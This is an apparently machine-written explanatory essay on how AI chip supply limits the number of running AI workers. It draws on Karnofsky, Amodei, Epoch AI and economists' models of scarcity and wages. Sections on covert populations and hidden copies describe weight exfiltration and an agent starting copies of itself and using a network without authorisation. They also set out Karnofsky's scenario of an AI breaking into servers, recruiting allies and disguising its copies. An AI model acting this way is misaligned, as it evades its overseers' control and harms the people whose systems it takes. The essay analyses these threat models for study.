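# How far the world's supply of AI chips limits the size of an AI workforce

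## What an AI workforce is and how chips limit its size

An AI workforce is a population of running AI systems that do work people would otherwise do. A developer that has trained a capable model can run as many copies of it as its hardware will hold. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has written that the hardware used to train a model could later run "millions of instances" of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected an AI workforce equivalent to perhaps 100 million people. *Counting AGIs*, a November 2024 essay that collects such forecasts, compares 100 million AIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to a doubling of the US workforce.

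Developers can copy a capable AI's files for almost nothing, but each running copy uses chips, memory and electricity for as long as it works. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on telling AI agents apart, says, "An AI with no compute cannot even run." Compute is the capacity of AI chips to do calculations, or the amount of calculation done. The size of an AI workforce depends on how much compute exists, how much of it goes to running AI, and how much it takes to do one person's work.

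### Training, inference and the work of a chip

A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long computation that sets those numbers, and inference is running the finished model. Training a model takes the same amount of computation however many copies later run, whereas inference takes more with every copy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing and AI, gives an example in *Train once, deploy many* of a developer that doubles its compute for inference, which lets it run twice as many copies and get twice the output without training anything new. The chips that trained a model can also run it, which is why Amodei and others use the size of a training run to estimate how many copies could run.

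Language models read and write text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word. To write one token, a chip carries out roughly two arithmetic operations (FLOP), a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter the model uses. A model that uses 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token. The H100, an Nvidia chip that AI developers widely adopted in 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second (FLOP/s) when it works with 8-bit numbers. If arithmetic were the only limit, it could write almost 10,000 tokens a second with such a model.

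Since chips differ in speed, analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides each chip's on-paper 8-bit speed by that of the H100 to get its value in H100-equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's later GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100e.

Chips fall far short of their peak speed when they write text, mainly because of memory. A chip first reads the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. It then writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it has to fetch the model's weights from memory again, along with the KV cache, a stored record of the session so far. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the arithmetic units sit idle in this phase. The writing speed depends on memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can fetch each second. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026)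 calculates that an H100 chip using 16-bit numbers can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, but writing for a single session requires only one operation per byte. A chip that served one user at a time would therefore write at about 1/295 of its peak speed.

Operators get round this by serving many sessions together. All the sessions use the same weights, as *FlashAccel* (2026) notes, so a chip can fetch the weights once and apply them to the whole batch. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the batch size at which fetching and arithmetic take equally long:

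batch size = bytes per parameter × peak FLOP/s ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

At two bytes per parameter, the H100's specifications imply a threshold of 295 simultaneous sessions. Adding sessions up to that number takes almost no extra chip time, but adding more slows every session down.

The formula assumes short sessions. It doesn't hold for long ones because each session needs its own working memory. In Singh's example, the weights of Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, fill 140 gigabytes, and a single session of 128,000 tokens adds another 42. A server with eight H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, would have room for the weights and eleven such sessions, far fewer than 295. *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) also concludes that working memory limits the number of simultaneous requests and therefore the gain from batching.

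Processing prompts can also limit how many sessions a chip can usefully run. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, total output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous sessions, or twelve per chip. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, an average length for AI coding, the limit falls to 130 sessions, or fewer than two per chip. It falls this far because the computation needed to process a prompt grows faster than the prompt's length.

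### Files, instances and workers

A "copy" of an AI model can mean a stored file, a running session or a person's worth of work. Storing a file costs almost nothing, since the 140 gigabytes of Llama 3 70B fit on a portable drive. But stored files do no work, however many there are.

An instance is one running session of a model, with its own task and working memory. It needs memory and calculation for as long as it runs, but it has no chip to itself. *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* (Shiller, 2025) describes how clusters of chips interleave calculations for many chats, and Arbel and colleagues add that a single conversation can jump between chips in different parts of the world. This makes it hard to say what counts as the individual. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses several candidates from the philosopher David Chalmers, including the model, the hardware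 that runs it, and a thread of conversation that may pass from one model to another. The hardware limit is the same whichever candidate is right, because a rack running 870 sessions has to do the same arithmetic whether they amount to 870 individuals or one. Shiller (2026) can therefore base one of his two estimates in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* on trends in chip production and efficiency.

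An AI worker is the amount of running AI that does what one person does in an eight-hour day, on tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI used a similar unit in 2025 to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy. One of its comparisons used the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in a working day and eight tokens a second. At that rate, an instance of a model that writes 45 tokens a second does the work of a little over five people while it runs, and about sixteen if it runs around the clock, because a day has three eight-hour shifts. This comparison may overstate how much work the AI does. Epoch AI doubts that a model's token always represents as much work as a person's, and a model that needs a great many tokens to finish a job might take several instances to match one employee.

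Operators can also trade the number of instances against their speed, so a count of running instances is a poor guide to how much work they can do. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, imagines 1,000 specialised chips running a very large model in 2027. They could hold 440,000 sessions at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 sessions at 1,350 tokens a second. (Dean calls the sessions "copies" and reserves "instance" for a loaded set of weights.) At 240,000 tokens per working day, the slow arrangement is equivalent to about 7 million workers and the fast one to about 490,000. The number of sessions falls by a factor of 440, but the number of workers by a factor of only 15. Fast sessions use more chip time per token because they run in small batches and spread each model over more chips. In a simplified version of Erdil's model, which ignores limits on network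 bandwidth, writing at the highest attainable speed takes three times as much chip time per token as writing at the most efficient speed.

### The ceiling

*Counting AGIs* expresses the limit as a division: available compute, divided by the compute that one AI needs to run, gives the population. It helps to split the first term into its parts:

**AI workers = peak compute × share given to inference × utilisation ÷ compute per worker-day**

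Peak compute is the amount of calculation the chips could do in a day at their full rated speed. The share given to inference excludes chips used for training or research. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that does useful calculation, which Epoch AI assumed was 5 to 30 per cent for OpenAI's inference. Compute per worker-day is all the calculation needed to produce one person's daily output, including reading, which in AI coding can reach 25 tokens for every token written. The result is the ceiling, the largest number of AI workers that a given stock of chips could run at once.

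A hypothetical data centre with 100,000 H100e could do 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a day of 86,400 seconds, with the H100's peak speed rounded to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If half the chips do inference, at 10 per cent utilisation, they do 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP of useful work. If a worker-day takes a million tokens at 200 billion FLOP each, or 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, the ceiling is about 4.3 million workers. Because the chips work day and night, a human employer would need 4.3 million staff, in three shifts of 1.4 million, to match them. Changing any of these assumptions changes the ceiling proportionally, so if a worker-day takes ten million tokens, the ceiling drops to 430,000.

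*Counting AGIs* retraces a similar calculation for GPT-4 by Tom Davidson, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. He put the training run at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, an average of 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 10¹² FLOP per token, the same chips could generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at ten tokens a second each. Davidson did not adjust separately for utilisation because the average speed achieved in training already includes it, but inference tends to use chips less efficiently. Dean assumes 30 to 40 per cent utilisation for a developer's compute in general and 10 per cent for serving customers in 2024. Those figures would reduce Davidson's 300,000 copies to between 75,000 and 100,000.

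The formula counts computation, although memory is often the tighter limit. Epoch AI accounts for this through lower utilisation, and acknowledges that a more detailed model would track memory bandwidth directly. Dean tracks it directly when he counts sessions. His hypothetical 2027 chip equals 100 H100s in computation and 200 in memory bandwidth. For such chips, a ceiling calculated from H100e using utilisation figures from older chips could be too low by a factor of two.

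### Unsanctioned copies and unsanctioned conduct

One of two worries about a large AI workforce is a covert population, meaning copies that run without the knowledge or permission of those responsible for the model or the chips. This could happen if someone stole a model's weights, or if a model copied its own weights out to the internet, which Arbel and colleagues discuss as "weight exfiltration". These copies would need chips like any others, so the world's chip supply sets an upper limit on how many could run, and the number of idle chips indicates how many could run without displacing other users.

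The other worry is that permitted copies will do things nobody authorised. Arbel and colleagues open with an invented case from 2030, in which a user lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself and brings in several other companies' models. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because the household has been using a defence contractor's network. The user had approved the job, and the unlawful step took no more hardware than a lawful one would have. Counting chips would hardly help here, because the chips were doing paid work for a customer throughout. The story also includes an agent that no company will admit is its own. The two worries can therefore overlap, since a permitted agent may start more copies without its user's knowledge, inside an account that looks ordinary.

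A low limit on how much work AI can do does not remove either worry, because some kinds of harm take very little work.

### What is in dispute

Estimates of the size of an AI workforce differ mostly because of uncertainty about the compute each worker needs, the number of chips in operation and how much of their capacity other uses leave free. The compute needed per worker is the least certain, since it depends on the size of the model, the length of its sessions and the number of tokens it takes to match a person's daily work. The stock of chips is easier to estimate, but sales figures overstate how many are in use, and Epoch AI allows between one and a half and six months for a chip to go from sale to operation. Customers' requests, training, research and systems such as recommendation engines all use the same stock, so a covert population of AI workers would have to run on the capacity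 they leave free or take capacity from them.

The last quantity is visibility, meaning how large a population of AI workers could run before somebody noticed. Ownership complicates this because the firm that owns a chip is often not the firm whose model runs on it. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

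## The case that data centres could host a dangerously large AI workforce

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made this case in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks that AI systems could overpower humanity even if they had only roughly human ability, provided there were enough of them and they worked together. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Earlier writers on AI takeover, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had mostly imagined a system far more intelligent than any human, which could hack software across the world or invent new weapons.

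He asks readers to suppose that AI systems want to do this, "for some weird reason", and considers whether they could succeed. Computing power matters to the argument because it determines how many AI systems there could be.

### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky starts from the difference between the computation needed to train a model and to run it. Processing a token in training takes about three times as much computation as in inference, because the chips run the model forwards and then work backwards to adjust its weights. The computation used to train a model could therefore generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. For a hypothetical model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is 45 trillion. If a day of human thought equals 240,000 tokens, this amounts to almost 190 million working days, or the work of 750,000 people for a year.

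This difference widens as models grow. Developers usually train a larger model on proportionally more text, so a model with ten times as many parameters takes a hundred times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. The hardware that trained the larger model could therefore run ten times as many copies of it as the smaller model's training hardware could run of the smaller model.

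Karnofsky took his framework from a draft report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). TAI is "transformative AI", meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much calculation it would take to train such a system, using biological quantities such as the computation in a human brain as reference points. In a footnote, Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that one copy runs on 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, about a twentieth of an H100's peak speed. He then divides one by the other:

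**10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP/s = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years**

The training hardware could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky describes this as "several hundred million copies for about a year each". A workforce of 300 million would be more than 1,000 times the size of Google's staff and equal to between 5 and 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. If the copies worked at human speed around the clock, they would be equivalent to about 900 million AI workers on eight-hour shifts.

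Karnofsky chose both inputs to describe AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036. He assumes that the AI needs about a tenth as much compute to run as Cotra's central estimate. His training run is about ten times larger than her central estimate of what would be available in 2036, and one of her methods gives a 30 per cent chance that a run of that size would be enough to produce transformative AI. If the largest run in 2036 were only 10²⁹ FLOP, and that were enough, the same calculation would give 30 million copy-years. He also warns that Cotra's report is a "bounding exercise", and says he treats transformative AI as one system from one training run only to keep the example simple. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends Cotra's method but agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard of it.

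Karnofsky accepts that hostile AIs would have a harder time if people tried to switch off their servers, but he expects a large population of AIs to find a way round this. The AIs might persuade or threaten people into renting property for them, or use security holes to make a company's servers appear to be doing ordinary work. He calls this part of the essay "necessarily speculative".

### The calculation with a real training run

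In September 2025, the largest published estimate of the computation used in a training run was Epoch AI's figure of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per copy, that much computation could run one copy for 5 × 10¹² seconds. This is about 160,000 copy-years, 2,000 times fewer than in Karnofsky's example. The number of copies the training chips could run at once depends on how long the training lasted. If it took 100 days, the same chips could run about 580,000 copies for another 100 days. Larger training runs may exist, since developers often keep these figures secret, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes.

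The hardware that trained the models of 2025 therefore could not have run hundreds of millions of copies of the system Karnofsky describes. This shows how much his conclusion depends on the size of the training run. It does not refute him, because he was writing about a human-level system trained a decade later in a much larger run. If developers instead reach human-level AI with ten times the computing used to train Grok 4, and a copy still needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the training hardware will supply 1.6 million copy-years.

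A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP by 2036 is possible on recent trends. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate it would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper on how AI could speed up research, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect slower growth of about 2.5 times a year over the coming decade as developers run into limits on power and other inputs. Even at that rate, training compute would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in about 2033.

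The cost could also become affordable if chips keep improving. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, so a run 2,000 times larger would have cost about $1 trillion at the same prices. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 each year. At that rate, the larger run would cost about $36 billion by 2036.

Such a run would still need far more hardware than the world had in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that 12 to 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of that year. Running together at full rated speed, they would have taken 12 to 16 months to do 10³⁰ FLOP. At a third of that speed, which is more realistic for training, they would have taken three to four years.

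Developers may also decide against ever larger training runs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each of OpenAI's main GPT models used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, until GPT-5 in 2025. Continuing the pattern would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5.

Developers can instead improve a model's answers by letting it do more calculation on each one. If a new model uses a hundred times as much calculation for each task, the chips that trained it can run only a hundredth as many copies, as the philosopher Toby Ord explains in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought. This is a serious problem for Karnofsky's argument, which depends on running a model still taking much less calculation than training it.

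### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei expects a large AI workforce much sooner. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do through a computer. He says the resources used to train it could run millions of instances, a number that matches the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Each instance could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, alone or with others, although the physical world and other software might slow it down.

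Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world. He thinks a national security adviser would have to treat them as a grave threat. He uses the 50 million as an illustration and does not derive it from a hardware budget. If a few million AI instances each worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, they would do the work of tens or hundreds of millions of people.

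Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough computing by the end of 2027 for more than 225 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. At 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, this is about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. If a copy of an AI model needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to work at human speed, as Karnofsky assumed, the site could run roughly 18 million copies. If the computing each copy needs rises in proportion to its speed, the site could instead run 1.8 million copies at ten times human speed, or 180,000 at a hundred times.

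Lower utilisation during inference would cut all of these figures to a third or a quarter, while 8-bit arithmetic, which Lee did not assume, could double them. The largest site expected for 2027 could therefore run millions of copies at human speed, but not millions at a hundred times human speed. This conclusion depends on Karnofsky's estimate of the compute needed to run each copy, which nobody can measure until a human-level system exists.

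Amodei thinks powerful AI could be one or two years away but might take considerably longer, and says that nothing in his essay is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". His agreement with Karnofsky is weaker evidence than it might seem, because the two drew on some of the same thinking. Cotra says that her report emerged from discussions with Amodei and the researcher Paul Christiano, although the conclusions are her own.

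### How the population could grow

Karnofsky regards several hundred million copies as a starting point. The copies could do paid work, and whoever ran them could spend the income on more hardware, which might take the population into the billions. The copies could also research ways to run more copies on the same chips. More copies would do more research, and he thinks this could lead to explosive growth.

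MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast the "AI population" could grow if the trends of early 2025 continued. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5. Less than three years later, a model with better test results cost about $0.04, a fall of 500-fold, or roughly tenfold a year. The computing available for inference was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives 25-fold annual growth in the number of AI copies of a given ability. At that rate, 160,000 copies would become 100 million in two years.

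However, a fall in price is an imperfect measure of a fall in the computing needed. The two models in the comparison have 175 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the smaller one needs about 22 times less computation per token. The rest of the 500-fold fall must have come from other sources, such as better chips, more efficient serving and lower profit margins. Lower margins do not let the same chips run more copies, and the growth in computing already includes the better chips.

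MacAskill and Moorhouse also support the tenfold figure with a theoretical argument. They estimate that "effective compute" for training, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. They then assume that doubling effective training compute halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But in a footnote they use research on the best size for a language model to derive a less favourable rule, in which halving the running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. On that rule, a tenfold gain in training makes models only about three times cheaper to run, and the AI population grows eightfold a year. At that rate, 160,000 copies would become about 80 million in three years.

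Both growth rates assume that operators use every gain to run more copies with the same ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that, in practice, people tend to use models close to the best available. Much of the gain would then produce more capable copies, which might be more useful or more dangerous than a larger number of weaker ones.

These trends come mostly from human research and investment. Karnofsky's feedback loop would need AI to speed them up by itself. For software progress to keep accelerating without more chips, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that AI research would meet this condition. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident in a 2025 paper summarised in Forethought's *Our research*. They identify two obstacles, the months it takes to train each new system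 and the computing power that experiments need, but think there are ways round both. Ord is more doubtful. He argues that growth can accelerate towards infinity only if the time each loop takes shrinks almost to nothing, although growth could still be faster than exponential without this.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, simulates a wider loop that includes chips and the economy to estimate the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess is that this advance would require 10,000 times as much effective compute for training. Human investment alone would achieve this in about eight years. In the full simulation, AI also takes over part of the research on software and chips and raises economic output, which pays for more computing. This shortens the time to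 about five years with his preferred inputs. When he varies the inputs to reflect his uncertainty, the median is about three years, with a tenth of the results below ten months and a tenth above twelve years.

Davidson counts a task as automated only if there are enough copies of the AI to replace everyone who does it. He finds that computing power for running AI is "rarely a bottleneck". In a separate post on the main lessons of this research, he writes that if nobody has trained human-level AI by about 2035, there will be enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI systems of the time.

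These results partly reflect his view that human-level AI is very hard to train. His median estimate is that training would take 10³⁶ FLOP with the algorithms of 2020. Even if better algorithms reduce that requirement, a world capable of such a training run would also have a great deal of hardware for running copies. If human-level AI is much easier to train, it will arrive when there are fewer chips, and the number of copies could matter much more. Davidson's work also extends Cotra's report, so it is not an independent check on Karnofsky's.

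The simulation also limits how quickly money can buy more computing. Davidson guesses that world spending on AI computing could double about every three years, partly because chip factories take so long to build. An AI workforce that earned money could rent more chips before new factories opened, but it would take most of them from other users. He also expects shortages of machinery and equipment to slow growth. His "wild guess" is that unlimited human-level AI with no extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold.

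### Hidden copies in a world with little human-level AI

Karnofsky thinks that restricting human-level AI to a tiny share of the world's computing power could increase the danger. Any large stock of computing power could host many AIs, whether or not it does so already, a situation he describes with the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Because few other human-level AIs would be running, an escaped one would have little competition for server space.

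In Karnofsky's example, a single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself. The copies recruit human allies and make money to pay for more server space. Eventually the allies are running a huge number of AIs. To an outsider, this might look like a group of people renting servers for a financial trading business. The scenario requires only one AI that can find enough security holes to get free, and Karnofsky considers this a big concern given the poor state of cybersecurity.

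Even a population that started with ten copies would reach about ten million after doubling twenty times, but it would be hard to hide. At 10 per cent utilisation, a copy that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s takes up half an H100, so ten million copies would need five million H100e. That is between 31 and 42 per cent of the H100e that Epoch AI estimates were in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. A population of 100,000 would need 50,000 H100e, less than half a per cent of the total. Karnofsky's argument is therefore more plausible for a hidden workforce the size of a large company's than for one comparable in size to the human population, at least until the stock of chips is much larger.

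The reason human-level AI is scarce also matters. If governments or companies choose to restrict it, chips may still be available to anyone, including escaped copies, who can rent or break into them. If it is scarce because each copy needs a lot of computing power, or because other work already fills the chips, escaped copies would face the same shortage as everyone else and have to pay market prices for any computing power they rented.

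### The premises

Most of the premises behind these arguments are empirical, though some cannot be tested until human-level AI exists. The main exception is Karnofsky's assumption, made for the sake of argument, that the copies would act together against people.

| Premise | Argument that needs it | Kind of premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training takes far more calculation than running one copy | Large population | Empirical, testable now | True of language models, but less so when they calculate more for each answer |
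| Human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ FLOP to train | Large population | Empirical, a forecast | The largest known run in September 2025 was 2,000 times smaller |
| One human-level copy runs on about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Both | Empirical, a forecast | An estimate by analogy with the brain, with wide error bars |
| Developers would use their training chips to run copies | Large population | Empirical, about company decisions | The chips can do both jobs, but developers also want them for the next model |
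| Copies can earn money and make AI more efficient | Both | Empirical, partly testable now | Running costs have fallen quickly, mostly through human research; MacAskill and Moorhouse give a self-sustaining software loop about even odds |
| An AI can break into servers and spread without discovery | Hidden copies | Empirical, testable in part | Karnofsky relies on the general weakness of cybersecurity |
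| Chips are available for hidden copies | Hidden copies | Empirical, testable now | Depends on how much capacity other users leave free |
| The copies act together against people | Both | Assumed for the sake of argument | Counts of chips cannot test it |

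## The case that scarce hardware keeps an AI workforce small

Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies assumes a training run 2,000 times larger than the largest one known in September 2025. People who expect an AI workforce to stay small start instead from the chips that already exist, which could do only a small part of the world's work. They add that owners will use scarce chips for whatever earns the most, and that making new chips takes much longer than copying a model.

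### A few million workers in a labour force of 3.8 billion

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference chips could run 7 million AI workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The human labour force is far larger. *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply* (Lennon, 2026) reports that the International Labour Organization (ILO) expects 186 million people to be unemployed in 2026, or 4.9 per cent of the labour force. These figures imply a labour force of about 3.8 billion, including people looking for work. OpenAI's 7 million AI workers would equal about 0.2 per cent of it, or one for every 540 people, and 300 million would equal about 8 per cent.

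This comparison is rough. The ILO counts anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week, according to Our World in Data's *Work and Employment* (2026), so many of the 3.8 billion do much less than a full day's work. Many others farm, clean or build, which a language model can't do. The AI workers in the estimate can do only the tasks that AI could already do in 2025. Epoch AI concludes that 7 million of them would be too few to cause explosive economic growth even if they could fully replace people.

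OpenAI has only part of the world's chips. *Compute as People*, by the blogger caseymilkweed, makes a rough estimate for all of them, starting from Nvidia chips equivalent to about 4 million H100s at the end of 2024. Tests by METR, which measures how well AI does long tasks, suggest that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert work, at least on software tasks that models complete reliably. The chips could therefore do the work of 8 million experts at any moment, or about 1 per cent of the world's roughly 1 billion knowledge workers. Because chips can work around the clock, they would equal 24 million AI workers on eight-hour days, or 2.4 per cent. The estimate assumes that every chip is used only for inference, which leaves none for training.

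### Scarce chips and comparative advantage

If there are too few chips for AI to do everything, somebody has to choose what AI does and what people do. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, an essay on his economics blog, Smith (2024) accepts that AI may become better than people at every task. He argues that people could still have well-paid jobs, as long as something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people.

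Smith's argument uses comparative advantage, an idea from trade theory. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less by doing that task than another producer would. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but employs the secretary anyway, because his time is worth more spent on deals. Limited compute puts AI in the same position, since a chip busy with one job can't do another.

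In Smith's example, an AI doctor uses some compute to provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. The same compute could do electrical engineering worth $2,000. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the human doctor.

The doctor's income depends on how scarce compute remains. Suppose five human appointments are worth as much as one AI appointment, so each human appointment saves a fifth of the compute an AI appointment uses. If the compute for an AI appointment costs $2,000, that fifth costs $400, and the doctor can charge the full $200 that the human appointment is worth. If new data centres bring the cost down to $500, the doctor still has a comparative advantage but can charge no more than $100, half as much as before.

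When readers objected that compute would become extremely cheap, Smith replied that abundant AI would make society richer and so increase spending on the best uses of AI, which would keep up the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. His reply requires demand for AI to grow at least as fast as the supply of compute, which comparative advantage does not guarantee. Comparative advantage explains why people might keep some work, but their wages could still fall below what they need to live on.

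Smith recognises this danger. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived because the land and labour needed to keep them had more profitable uses. People and AI both need energy, and the owners of AI might bid up its price until people could not afford fuel or food. He thinks other obstacles to making chips may prevent this, and cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. When he reposted the essay about two years later, he stressed that he had called good jobs possible, not certain, and he supported some legal limit on the energy and land that data centres use. Steve Newman argues in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the concept rests on simplifying assumptions that do not hold in a world with strong AI.

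Smith's argument gives only limited support to the view that an AI workforce will stay small. He thinks people could keep their jobs however much AI there is, so his conclusion could hold with ten million AI workers or ten billion. But his reasoning does show that even someone who already owns the chips must give up other valuable uses of them to run another copy.

### Restrepo's model of wages and growth

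Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, uses the cost of compute to set an upper limit on wages. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy that has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of compute. (He has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) For each kind of work, he assumes:

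**work done = human labour + compute used ÷ compute needed to replace one person**

People and chips can therefore replace each other at a fixed rate, which differs from task to task. He also assumes that the supply of compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. He concludes that chips will eventually be used in all bottleneck work, while some supplementary work may be left entirely to people. If a bottleneck task were left to people alone, their limited numbers would hold back the economy even as compute grew, so using chips for it would eventually be worthwhile.

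Once this has happened, people whose work chips also do earn:

**wage = compute needed to replace the worker × value of a unit of compute**

People whose work is not worth automating earn less than this limit, since employers would otherwise use chips. Output grows as fast as compute, but wages level off, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero.

Total wages are still at least as high as before AGI. Restrepo proves this by imagining workers who move to a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they could produce more there than they add to the AI economy, a competitive economy would already have them working that way. The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs.

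Fortune (2026) reported that Restrepo expects most human work will not be automated. In his paper, he more cautiously calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo's paper. Other inputs, such as rare earth minerals, may also be scarce. Restrepo's proof compares an AGI economy with one that has no automation by compute, so it doesn't show that workers would gain by moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also point out that he takes the growth of compute as given, without explaining who would pay for it or whether it could continue.

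Restrepo's long-run conclusions apply to a world with vastly more hardware than existed in 2025. He cites estimates that a human brain does between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At the lower figure, matching 3.8 billion workers would take 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, or about 1.9 billion H100 equivalents at full speed, which is 120 to 160 times Epoch AI's estimate of the stock in operation at the end of 2025. If the stock doubled every year, it would reach that size in about seven years, or in about seventeen years if matching a brain takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The model therefore supports the case for a period of scarcity, but not for a permanently small AI workforce.

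Restrepo describes two ways an economy could reach this point. If chips are the main limit, firms automate a task only when they can spare enough compute, and total wages rise smoothly. If AI's abilities are the main limit, firms automate each task as soon as AI can do it, and some wages drop suddenly. A model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Smith discusses, also produces a sudden but incomplete collapse in wages when AI takes over the last human task.

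Prices in 2025 suggest that AI's abilities were a tighter limit than chips, at least in software. An engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour spent debugging a program, and Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 could do the same task for $1 to $10. If chips had been too scarce for such work, customers would probably have bid the price up close to the engineer's wage. The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers may have kept prices low to attract customers.

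### How long the scarcity could last

A model's files take seconds to copy, but a new chip can take up to six months to come into use after its sale. Davidson also expects world spending on AI computing to double only about every three years. An AI workforce that already uses its chips at full capacity therefore can't double overnight unless it takes chips from other users or uses its own more efficiently.

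Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can keep growing as fast as it has. Annual improvement in the performance of ordinary processors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but their components are approaching the size of atoms, which makes further gains harder. Without better chips or algorithms, the cost of compute would rise in proportion to the amount used, and firms might not find it worthwhile to automate everything they could. Thompson and colleagues cite a study of computer vision which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

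However, more efficient software could end the scarcity much sooner. Caseymilkweed notes that the price of running a GPT-4-level model fell from about $40 to $0.10 per million tokens in less than two years. The blogger calculates that if running costs kept falling at least tenfold a year, the world's chips could replace 10 per cent of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027. This projection probably overstates the growth, since part of any fall in price comes from lower profit margins. A cheaper GPT-4-level model also can't replace an expert whose work requires a more capable model.

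How long an AI workforce would stay small depends heavily on the speed of these software gains. OpenAI's 7 million AI workers would have to increase 540-fold to match the human labour force. This would take nine years if their number doubled every year along with the number of chips. It would take about three years if their number grew eightfold a year and two years if it grew 25-fold a year, the two growth rates derived from MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures.

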